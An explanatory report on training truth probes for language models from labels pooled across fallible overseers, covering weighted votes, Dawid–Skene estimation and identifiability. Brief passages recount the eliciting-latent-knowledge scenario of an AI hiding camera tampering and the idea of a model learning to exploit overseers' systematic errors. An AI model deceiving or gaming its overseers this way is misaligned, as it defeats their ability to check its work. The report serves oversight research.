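# Training truth probes on the labels of many unreliable overseers

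## Probes, overseers and the missing true labels

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the activations a model produces while reading a claim to estimate whether the claim is true. To train one, researchers need claims labeled true or false. Anyone can label "The city of Paris is in France", but the people and AI systems available to judge whether a long proof is correct or a clinical decision was sound will often be wrong, and researchers have no true labels to check their answers against.

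Statisticians have studied since the 1970s how to recover the truth from several unreliable sources. Their methods suggest a way to train probes on hard questions by collecting labels from many fallible sources, inferring from the pattern of agreement which labels are probably right, and training on the inferred labels. Whether this works depends mostly on what kinds of errors the sources make.

### How a linear probe works

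Most truth probes are linear, which makes them simple enough to describe in full. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a standard recipe. They feed a claim to the model, choose one layer, and record the activations at the last token (a token is the unit of text a model reads; here it is the closing full stop), because by then the model has taken in the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, this yields 4,096 numbers per claim. Subtract from each number its average over the training claims and call the resulting list h. The probe itself is another list of 4,096 numbers, the weight vector w. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, w · h, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into a score between 0 and 1:

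p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. The score serves as the probe's probability that the claim is true.

The label y is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The logistic loss is −log p when the label is "true" and −log(1 − p) when it is "false", so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. During training, an optimiser adjusts w in small steps to reduce the average loss, and each claim changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)h. In that expression, only the label y indicates whether the claim is true. A wrong label therefore moves w in the wrong direction, and the change is largest when the probe was confidently right.

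*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, based on a one-layer toy model, for why a model would have a direction for truth. In the toy model's training text, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so a network that separates the two predicts the following words better. The toy model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

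The direction can be narrow even when the labels are correct, as they were in the experiments by Poulis and colleagues. When they trained probes on plain statements about cities, the probes in layers 4 to 10 classified those statements almost perfectly but got almost all of the negated versions wrong ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). They had picked up something about the form of the sentence. Probes in the middle layers did much better on negations, but claims that take several steps of counting or arithmetic to check stayed difficult.

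### Why read activations at all

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons not to rely on a model's own answers. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and a model trained to produce text people rate highly may output errors the raters cannot detect. In either case, the model might hold the right information and still state something false.

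Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, after a report from the Alignment Research Center. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what the security camera will show. Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine. To predict the picture correctly in the second case, the model must in some sense represent the tampering, yet a person watching the predicted video sees nothing wrong. They ask how to train a component that reads the model's internal state and reports what happened to the diamond. A truth probe is a very simple candidate for that component.

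There is decent evidence that models hold facts they do not express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions (who married whom, which label released a record) and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They ranked the answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them, and separately by a linear classifier on the model's internal representations. The classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

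Some researchers doubt that such results are evidence of an internal record of truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared correct answers with false ones that a model builds from strong associations, and found that the model produces both through nearly identical internal pathways. On this view, activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has stored, and a probe would tend to fail on the model's own familiar misconceptions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists another concern as an open question in its *Interpretability* agenda, which is whether researchers looking for a model's own beliefs sometimes find what it thinks its user believes.

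A probe is a second source of evidence about a claim, with faults of its own. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that such a method is useful even when it is no more accurate than the existing sources, provided its errors are uncorrelated with those of the model's outputs and of human annotators. This sets a demanding standard for the labels, because a probe that learns its labelers' mistakes will repeat them, which defeats the main reason for building it.

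### Overseers and the ways they err

In this report, an overseer is a person or AI system that labels claims as true or false and is sometimes wrong. A panel is the set of overseers who label the same claims. A claim's true label is whether the claim is true, which the panel's labels never directly reveal.

Overseers can disagree widely. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), annotators judged whether decisions by clinical AI systems contained an error that needed correcting, and whether the decisions were unacceptable. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement, was 0.28 on the first question and 0.04 on the second. AI overseers can be unreliable too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a leading commercial model judged whether answers were consistent with the documents supplied, and on one dataset it was right 74.9% of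 the time.

In practice, some probes are trained on faulty labels. The stored labels used in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) marked some correct answers as incorrect, along with every answer the grading program could not parse. The logistic loss therefore rewards a probe for detecting unusual formatting as well as mistakes. Even flawless labels would leave some ambiguity because, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates, a probe cannot distinguish truth from any other property that coincides with it throughout the training set.

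A single accuracy figure describes an overseer poorly. An overseer who accepts every claim is 90% accurate on a set where 90% of the claims are true, despite being wrong about every false one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two numbers that amount to error rates: the probability of accepting a false claim, such as "4 + 7 = 3", and the probability of rejecting a true one, such as "4 + 7 = 11".

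The errors behind these rates come in four kinds, and they do very different damage.

An overseer might read "37 + 15 = 52", know that it is right, and click "false" through inattention. This random slip could have happened on any claim, and asking again or asking someone else will usually correct it.

A constant lean is a tendency towards one answer whatever the claim is about. An overseer that leans towards accepting will let through "The city of Dortmund is in Greece" as readily as any other false claim. AI judges lean strongly this way. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this agreeableness bias, and *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which AI judges correctly rejected fewer than 25% of bad outputs. Because the lean is regular, anyone who knows its size can allow for it by treating a "true" from this overseer as weak evidence and a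 "false" as strong evidence.

Item-dependent errors are harder to allow for, because their probability varies with features of the claim other than its truth. Suppose an overseer checks sums by looking only at the last digit. That overseer rejects "37 + 15 = 53" and accepts "37 + 15 = 62", although both are false. No fixed pair of error rates describes that overseer, because the rates change with the mix of claims. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured such errors in AI judges that compare two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested. Adding harmless padding to an answer also changed verdicts. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, starts from the observation that human evaluators' biases can also lead to systematic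 errors when they check the work of more capable models. These errors can mislead a probe because the feature behind them, such as text length, is probably easy to read from the activations too. If long claims are labelled "true" too often, a probe can lower its loss by learning length.

The last kind of error is one that the whole panel shares. Most nineteenth-century physicists would have accepted the claim "Light waves travel through an aether that fills space." *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the aether as an example of expert judgement failing systematically, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 changed the consensus. A panel of physicists in 1880 would have voted "true" almost unanimously, and a larger panel would only have made the verdict look more secure. A shared error is usually an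 item-dependent error whose weak spot is the same for every overseer, and a kind of claim on which this happens is a shared blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to be especially prone to correlated errors because they share training data, training processes and sometimes the same weights, though they add that human researchers share biases too.

### Systematic error as a research problem

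The report on eliciting latent knowledge mostly set label errors aside and focused on how training could go wrong even with perfect labels. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues conceded that their approach in some sense requires zero systematic error, because any such error favours a reporter that predicts what the human would say. They estimated roughly that a method needing 10,000 labelled examples can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. No panel on hard questions comes near that rate. Christiano and colleagues were still optimistic that data errors would be easier to deal with than their main problem, and they advised combining labels from "different people who might make different mistakes" with a small amount of extremely careful data.

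Anthropic's *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* distinguishes noisy oversight, as when experts disagree about a difficult problem, from oversight with systematic errors that a capable model learns to exploit. It compares such a model to a student who works out which flawed answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct.

UK AISI made the second problem a research area called "systematic human error" and invited proposals through The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million. In the problem as stated in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda, an AI model produces outputs whose quality is knowable in theory, even if it isn't immediately apparent. One or more people judge the outputs, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and developers use the judgements to train the model. The model knows more about the task than the judges and their assistants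 do, and the judges' limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, cognitive biases and moral blind spots affect the training signal. The problem is how developers can still end up with a model whose outputs are good. Its subproblems include weighting judgements by the judges' confidence and pooling the judgements of several people.

Noise and systematic error need different remedies, according to a separate post, UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Repeating a question averages out noise but doesn't help with systematic error, which requires asking different questions. Instead of assuming that judges are unbiased, the post makes the weaker assumption that they are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. The post is about debate between AI systems, but one of its warnings also applies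 to probes: errors that are rare among everyday questions can be common among the questions someone has reason to ask. An overseer who is right about 98% of ordinary claims may be wrong about most of the hard ones for which people want a probe.

### Pooling the votes

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes the two main ways to do without labels on hard questions. One is to train on easy claims that people can verify and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The other is to use no labels and search for a logically consistent set of answers. Pooling instead uses fallible labels on hard claims and tries to correct those labels before training.

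The procedure starts with a table of votes, with a row for each claim and a column for each overseer. From this table alone, a statistical method estimates both the probability that each claim is true and each overseer's error rates. The probability is the claim's aggregated label, and the probe trains on it in place of the missing true label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) traces the approach to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 treated the true label as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that affects the data but is not observed.

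Adding overseers makes the majority label much more accurate if their errors are independent. When each overseer is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 98% of the time. If all nine err on the same claims, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

The assumption that separates these cases is conditional independence: once the true label is fixed, one overseer's vote says nothing about another's. In symbols, for two votes v₁ and v₂ and a true label y,

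P(v₁, v₂ | y) = P(v₁ | y) · P(v₂ | y)

Votes can satisfy this assumption and still agree most of the time, because good overseers usually vote for the true label. The assumption concerns only the agreement that the true label doesn't explain.

Two doctors each judge whether a patient's wrist is broken. Half the patients have a fracture, and each doctor says "broken" for 90% of the patients with one and 10% of those without. If the doctors order separate scans and make unrelated mistakes, both will wrongly say "broken" for only 1% of the patients without a fracture. Two votes for "broken" then put the odds of a fracture at 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. If they read the same scan instead, each is still as accurate alone, but when a mark that looks like a crack misleads one, it also misleads the other. If they always give the same reading, the second opinion adds no information,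 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A statistician who saw only the two votes and assumed independence would report 99% and understate the chance of a mistake about eightfold.

Random errors satisfy the assumption that overseers' votes are independent once the true label is known, and so does a constant bias toward one label, even if every overseer has it. Errors that depend on the claim violate the assumption when two overseers react to the same feature of a claim, and a shared blind spot violates it completely. For AI judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* names shared prompts and shared failure modes as likely causes of dependence. The panel of nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

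## How the Dawid–Skene method estimates truth from votes

The simplest way to combine a panel's votes is to count them. As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, majority vote implicitly assumes that all annotators are equally reliable. That assumption is costly when one overseer is much better than the others. Suppose three overseers err independently, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time. The majority is right in three situations:

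- all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324)
- the good overseer and exactly one of the weaker ones are right (2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432)
- both weaker overseers are right and the good one is wrong (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036)

The total is 79.2%. Listening only to the good overseer would give 90%.

A weighted vote can fix this. Each "true" adds the overseer's weight to a score, each "false" subtracts it, and the claim gets the label "true" if the score is positive. For an overseer with accuracy p who errs equally often on true and false claims, the right weight is the log-odds of being correct:

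w = ln(p / (1 − p))

An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, and 0.6 gives 0.41. The two weaker overseers have a combined weight of 0.81, so they never outvote the good one, and the panel is right 90% of the time. An overseer who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their "true" counts as evidence for "false".

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes than the weighted vote, provided the overseers err independently and true and false claims are equally common. Berend and Kontorovich give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). For any set of votes, either the claim is true and the overseers who accepted it were right, or it is false and the overseers who rejected it were right. Every rule has to pick one of these explanations, and the weighted vote always picks the more probable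 one. Berend and Kontorovich also show that a panel's chance of error falls roughly exponentially with the sum of (p − ½) · ln(p / (1 − p)) over its members, where p is each member's accuracy. An overseer with accuracy 0.9 adds 0.88 to that sum, about 22 times the 0.04 added by one with accuracy 0.6.

The weights depend on each overseer's accuracy, but measuring accuracy normally requires an answer key. Estimates from a short key can be misleading, because an overseer who answers all five of five test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight.

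### The model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records without an answer key. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the 1979 data, in which five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, giving seven ratings per patient and 315 in total.

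For claims that are either true or false, the model has few parts. Let π be the share of claims that are true. Each overseer j has the two error rates described earlier, written rⱼ for rejecting true claims and aⱼ for accepting false ones. The model assumes that these rates are the same for every claim and that the votes are conditionally independent. A panel of three therefore has seven unknown numbers. Since any pattern of votes can arise from a true claim or from a false one, its probability is a sum of two terms:

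P(votes) = π · ∏ⱼ P(voteⱼ | true) + (1 − π) · ∏ⱼ P(voteⱼ | false)

Here ∏ⱼ means the product over all overseers. Overseer j accepts a true claim with probability 1 − rⱼ and rejects it with probability rⱼ. The same overseer accepts a false claim with probability aⱼ and rejects it with probability 1 − aⱼ. Multiplying P(votes) over all the claims gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole table of votes given π and the error rates. The method estimates π and the error rates by finding the values that make the observed table most probable.

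Anyone who knew those numbers could get the probability that a claim is true from Bayes' rule, by dividing the first term of the sum by the whole sum. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln [P(true | votes) / P(false | votes)] = ln [π / (1 − π)] + Σ ln [(1 − rⱼ) / aⱼ] − Σ ln [(1 − aⱼ) / rⱼ]

The first sum runs over the overseers who accepted the claim and the second over those who rejected it. If an overseer's two error rates both equal 1 − p, both logarithms reduce to the earlier weight, ln(p / (1 − p)). Otherwise the overseer has one weight for accepting and another for rejecting, which is the exact correction for the agreeable AI judges described earlier. For example, an overseer who rejects 5% of true claims but accepts 60% of false ones adds only 0.46 to the score by accepting a claim and subtracts 2.08 by rejecting one.

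Now take a panel of three overseers, A, B and C, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, symmetric errors, and equal numbers of true and false claims. (Three is a realistic size. Meir, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations*, report that most practical tasks collect at most three labels per item.) Suppose only A accepts a claim. If the claim is true, A is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is false, A is wrong and the others are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability that the claim is true is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056), or about 0.49. The same calculation for the patterns with a majority for "true" gives:

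| Votes | Probability that the claim is true |
| --- | --- |
| All three accept | 0.99 |
| A and B accept, C rejects | 0.94 |
| A and C accept, B rejects | 0.84 |
| B and C accept, A rejects | 0.51 |

On this panel the weighted vote always picks the same label as the majority, and both are right 90.2% of the time, barely better than A alone. The advantage of the weighted vote is that it also gives a probability for each label. Majority vote labels all four patterns "true", although the last one has close to a 50% chance of being true.

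### Estimating the error rates and the labels together

Error rates are easy to estimate from true labels, and the labels are easy to estimate from error rates, but at the start both are missing. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between the two:

1. Give every claim its majority label, as a first guess.
2. Re-estimate π and the error rates as if the current labels were correct.
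3. Use the new rates to compute each claim's probability of being true, qᵢ for claim i, with the formula above.
4. Go back to step 2, now with these probabilities as the labels, and stop when the numbers barely change.

In step 2, a claim with a probability of 0.49 counts as 0.49 of a true claim and 0.51 of a false one. The new π is the average of the qᵢ, and the error rates are weighted counts:

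rⱼ = (sum of qᵢ over the claims j rejected) / (sum of qᵢ over all claims)

aⱼ = (sum of 1 − qᵢ over the claims j accepted) / (sum of 1 − qᵢ over all claims)

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) states that the ideal weighted vote and the Dawid–Skene method use the same formula for the label. The ideal vote counts errors against true labels, while Dawid–Skene estimates the errors by EM.

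To see the algorithm at work, suppose A, B and C vote on 1,000 claims and every pattern turns up exactly as often as the model predicts. They are unanimous on 510 claims. C is the lone dissenter on 230, B on 150 and A on 110. Measured against the majority, A's accuracy is therefore 0.89, B's is 0.85 and C's is 0.77. B and C look better than they are because the answer key includes their own votes. Later rounds gradually correct this:

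| Estimates | A | B | C | Probability of truth if only A accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the majority labels | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| One round later | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Five rounds later | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Correct values | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

By then each round removes only about a seventh of the remaining error in A's accuracy. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) speeds it up with a "hard" version that assigns each item its single most likely label before re-estimating the rates. It converged up to 7.84 times faster with similar accuracy, but it has a drawback for training a probe. On the panel of A, B and C, it would stop immediately because the most likely labels are the majority labels from the start, and the last column would stay at 0.30.

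Small datasets cause another problem. According to Pullin and colleagues, EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and it did so in the 1979 paper. That isn't surprising, because the model had to estimate 63 numbers from the anaesthetists' 315 ratings. With four categories, each of the five raters has 12 free error rates, which makes 60, and the shares of the categories add three more. An error rate of exactly zero lets one overseer's vote overrule any number of others. The usual remedy is a prior, which works roughly like adding imaginary data. By default, the software by Pullin and colleagues treats each rater as if they had already rated eight items of each category and got 60% of them right.

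### Why the starting point matters

No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can still settle on a wrong solution. In an extreme case, every overseer starts with an accuracy of 0.5 and π starts at 0.5. Every claim then gets a probability of 0.5, the re-estimated rates carry no information about truth, and later rounds change nothing. Every solution also has a mirror image. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout, which gives A, B and C accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, leaves the probability of the votes unchanged. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the sensible solution, as long as the majority is right more often than not.

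Local optima lie between these cases. At a local optimum, every small change makes the fit worse, although a better fit exists elsewhere. Renjie He studied them in medical imaging in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026). In this setting, several doctors outline the same organ or tumour, and each point of the image is an item with two possible labels. The standard algorithm, STAPLE, is the two-error-rate model fitted by EM. In simulations with 20 random starts, 95% of the starts ended in a worse solution than the best one found. That is 19 of the 20, so every start except the best seems to have counted as a failure, perhaps including some that fell only slightly short. The spread of the results is more informative. With five raters, the overlap between the estimated and true outlines (on a scale from 0 to 1) differed by 0.54 between the best and worst starts. He's paper also summarises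 earlier work on brain scans by Van Leemput and Sabuncu, who found that the algorithm missed the best solution in 55% of cases with five raters.

The problem is worse when one category is rare. When the structure filled 5% of the image, STAPLE's overlap score was 0.28, while majority vote scored 0.84. At 0.5%, the scores were 0.05 and 0.56. A feedback loop causes this. If the algorithm gives the rare category too little probability, it lowers its estimate of how well the raters detect that category, then gives the category even less probability in the next round, until the category is almost empty. The same could happen with a panel judging claims that are nearly all true, where people most want to find the few false ones.

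Known answers can be used to set good initial error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had two language models classify code comments, and set their initial error rates from 400 human annotations. It also used a prior that favoured accurate labelers. The annotations and the prior probably both mattered a lot, because the votes of two labelers alone can't determine their error rates.

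### Spectral initialisation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, replace the initial guess with a calculation that needs no known answers. They divide the overseers into three groups and average the votes within each group. For one of the groups, let μ_T be the pair of average probabilities of voting "true" and "false" on a true claim, and μ_F the same pair for a false claim. Under conditional independence, only the true label links one group's votes to another's. The votes of two or three groups, multiplied together and averaged over all claims, therefore have a simple structure. After a matrix adjustment that expresses all the votes in terms of the chosen group, they become

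M₂ = π · μ_T ⊗ μ_T + (1 − π) · μ_F ⊗ μ_F

M₃ = π · μ_T ⊗ μ_T ⊗ μ_T + (1 − π) · μ_F ⊗ μ_F ⊗ μ_F

where ⊗ stands for the table of all products of the entries. The votes supply estimates of the left-hand sides, and the unknowns are on the right. A decomposition similar to finding the eigenvectors of a matrix (hence "spectral") recovers π, μ_T and μ_F, though not which of the two vectors belongs to true claims. To settle that, Zhang and colleagues assume that each group, on average, gives the correct label more often than any wrong one. They then work out each overseer's own error rates by comparing that overseer's votes with another group's, and pass the result to EM.

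They prove that, with this start, a single round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability, given enough overseers and items. The number of overseers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of items. The number of items is a bigger obstacle, because the bound on how many are needed grows with the inverse thirteenth power of a quantity that measures how well the groups separate the categories. If A, B and C each formed a group, that quantity would be 0.12 and the factor would be nearly a trillion. Real data need far fewer items than this worst-case bound, but with a bound this large, the theorem offers little reassurance about small panels.

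In practice the spectral start has made little difference to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared error rates on five crowdsourced datasets with between 39 and 762 workers:

| Task | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Whether one text implies another | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
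| Dog breeds | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Relevance of search results | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from estimating the error rates, and either starting point is good enough for that. On the document task, even the better method got about 30% of the labels wrong.

### When the weights stop helping

These results seem to conflict with He's advice to use majority vote by default for panels of up to ten. In He's simulations with seven or more raters, STAPLE's output was nearly identical to the result of a simple cut-off on the share of raters who marked each point. The findings could both hold, because the log-odds formula gives overseers with the same error rates the same weights, so the score depends only on how many of them accepted the claim. Estimating the weights helps when the overseers differ a lot in quality, as anonymous online workers often do.

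He also points out that a large number of unanimous items pushes the raters' estimated error rates together, making the raters look more alike than they are. Easy claims could have this effect on a panel of overseers. Suppose the three overseers from the start of this section, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, label 100 hard claims together with 900 easy ones on which each of them is right 99% of the time. Their overall accuracies are 98.1%, 95.1% and 95.1%. Even if EM estimated these averages perfectly, the weights would be 3.94 for the good overseer and 2.97 for each of the others. The two weaker overseers could then outvote the good one again on the hard claims, and the panel's accuracy on those claims would fall back to 79.2%.

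## When agreement alone reveals the error rates

EM finds error rates that fit the votes, but other error rates might fit equally well. In the example panel, overseer B is right 80% of the time and overseer C 70%. If half of the claims are true, they both accept 31% of the claims, both reject 31%, and split on the other 38%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) points out that many other pairs of accuracies would produce exactly these percentages, such as 90% and 65%, or 75% and 74%. Collecting votes on more claims would make the percentages more precise, but it would not show which pair of accuracies is correct.

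Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, treat identifiability as a question of whether someone who knew the exact frequency of every voting pattern could work out the error rates. Estimation is the separate question of how close one can get to the right error rates with a limited number of claims. More claims help with estimation but can't make unidentifiable error rates identifiable.

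### Counting equations and unknowns

A panel of J overseers can produce 2^J patterns of votes. The pattern frequencies add up to 1, so 2^J − 1 of them are free to vary. Each overseer's two error rates and the share π of true claims are unknown, for a total of 2J + 1 unknowns.

| Overseers | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

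A single overseer who accepts half of the claims could be perfect, if half of them are true, or could be flipping a coin. With two overseers, there are still two more unknowns than equations. For B and C, it isn't enough to assume that each errs at the same rate on true and false claims and that half the claims are true, because that leaves two unknown accuracies and only one informative number, how often they agree (62%).

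Three overseers supply just enough equations to solve for the error rates. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same count for three imperfect diagnostic tests. Because no equations are left over to check the model, it will usually fit three overseers' votes perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that its assumptions hold.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution either, because some may repeat information in the others. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Goodman with four yes/no votes and three hidden classes instead of two. Its 15 free frequencies give 15 equations for only 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many solutions fit.

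### Solving for three overseers

With symmetric errors, the three-overseer problem has a short solution. Code "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, for both the votes and the true label y. Let z be +1 when an overseer is right and −1 when the overseer is wrong, so that the vote is v = y · z. Multiply the votes of A and B on the same claim:

v_A · v_B = (y · z_A) · (y · z_B) = z_A · z_B

The true label drops out because y² is always 1. The average of z for an overseer with accuracy p is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Call this number b. It is 1 for a perfect overseer, 0 for one who guesses and negative for one who is wrong more often than right. Under conditional independence, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

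average of v_A · v_B = b_A · b_B

The left-hand side is the share of claims on which A and B agree minus the share on which they disagree, which anyone can count. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, A and B agreed on 740 and disagreed on 260, which gives 0.48. For A and C the result is 0.32, and for B and C it is 0.24. To isolate A, multiply the two products that contain b_A and divide by the one that doesn't:

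b_A² = (b_A · b_B) · (b_A · b_C) / (b_B · b_C) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So b_A is 0.8, and A's accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. The same step gives b² = 0.36 for B and 0.16 for C, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. After five rounds on the same votes, EM's estimate of A's accuracy was still 0.89. The calculation relies heavily on independence. If B and C shared some mistakes, the 0.24 would be too high and the calculation would underestimate A's accuracy.

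Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, extend this to larger panels. For each overseer, their algorithm picks the two others whose votes are most strongly related to each other and applies the formula to those three. They prove that the votes determine every accuracy if at least three overseers are informative (b is not zero) and the b values add up to more than zero. They also assume that true and false claims are equally common, although y cancels without this assumption.

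### Overseers who lean towards one answer

AI judges tend to accept too many claims, so a model with symmetric errors describes them poorly. Two overseers who accept nearly every claim will agree on most of them, even if neither can tell true from false. Replacing the average product with the covariance, which is the average product minus the product of the two averages, corrects for this. The covariance measures how much more often two overseers accept the same claims than expected from their overall acceptance rates.

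Code votes as 1 and 0 from here on, and let b be 1 − r − a, the probability of accepting a true claim minus the probability of accepting a false one. With symmetric errors this is the same b as before. Hanada and Futami give the covariance of two overseers as

C₁₂ = π(1 − π) · b₁ · b₂

The triple formula now returns π(1 − π) · b₁² instead of b₁², so the share of true claims has to come from somewhere else. It comes from a number T that involves all three overseers at once. For each claim, subtract from each vote that overseer's average, multiply the three differences, and average the result over all claims. If most claims are true, the occasional false claim pulls all three votes well below their averages together, which makes T negative. If most are false, T is positive. The exact relation is

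T² / (C₁₂ · C₁₃ · C₂₃) = 1 / (π(1 − π)) − 4

Suppose 80% of the claims are true, and the overseers accept 95%, 90% and 80% of the true claims and 35%, 40% and 40% of the false ones. Their b values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The covariances are 0.048, 0.0384 and 0.032, T is −0.01152, and the ratio is 2.25. So π(1 − π) is 1 / 6.25 = 0.16, and π is either 0.8 or 0.2. Because T is negative, π is 0.8, assuming the overseers are better than chance. The triple formula then gives b₁ = 0.6. The first overseer accepts 83% of all claims, so it accepts false ones at a rate of 0.83 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.35.

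### Larger panels

Kruskal proved a general theorem about tables of three variables in the 1970s, and Allman and colleagues showed how widely it applies. For each overseer, write down the probabilities of the possible votes, with one row for each hidden class. The Kruskal rank of this table is the largest number k for which every set of k rows is linearly independent. With r classes, the votes of three conditionally independent overseers determine all the unknowns, up to the naming of the classes, if every class has some members and

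k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2

With two classes, "true" and "false", the right-hand side is 6. Each overseer's table has only two rows, so its rank is at most 2, and the sum reaches 6 only if each of the three overseers votes differently on true claims than on false ones. An overseer who guesses has a table with two identical rows and a rank of 1, so the sum is at most 5.

To handle larger panels, Allman and colleagues divide the overseers into three groups and treat each group's pattern of votes as one vote with many possible values. They show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no overseers are enough for r classes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The result holds "generically", meaning that the exceptions (such as an overseer whose two rows are equal) have probability zero if the error rates are drawn at random.

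The formula is useful when claims differ in difficulty. Mixing easy and hard claims distorted the weights earlier. One could instead model four classes: easy and true, hard and true, easy and false, and hard and false. Five overseers would then be enough. But the number of classes must be known in advance, and someone would still have to decide which classes contain true claims.

The theorem uses the frequencies of complete voting patterns, and 20 overseers have more than a million possible patterns. Practical methods use pairs or triples of overseers instead. The best known is the spectral method from *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013), which puts the covariances of all pairs in a square table. Each entry off the diagonal is the same constant times b_i · b_j, so any two rows are proportional if the diagonal entries are ignored.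 In the example panel, A's number with C is 0.32 and B's is 0.24, a ratio of 4/3. Their numbers with a fourth overseer would have the same ratio.

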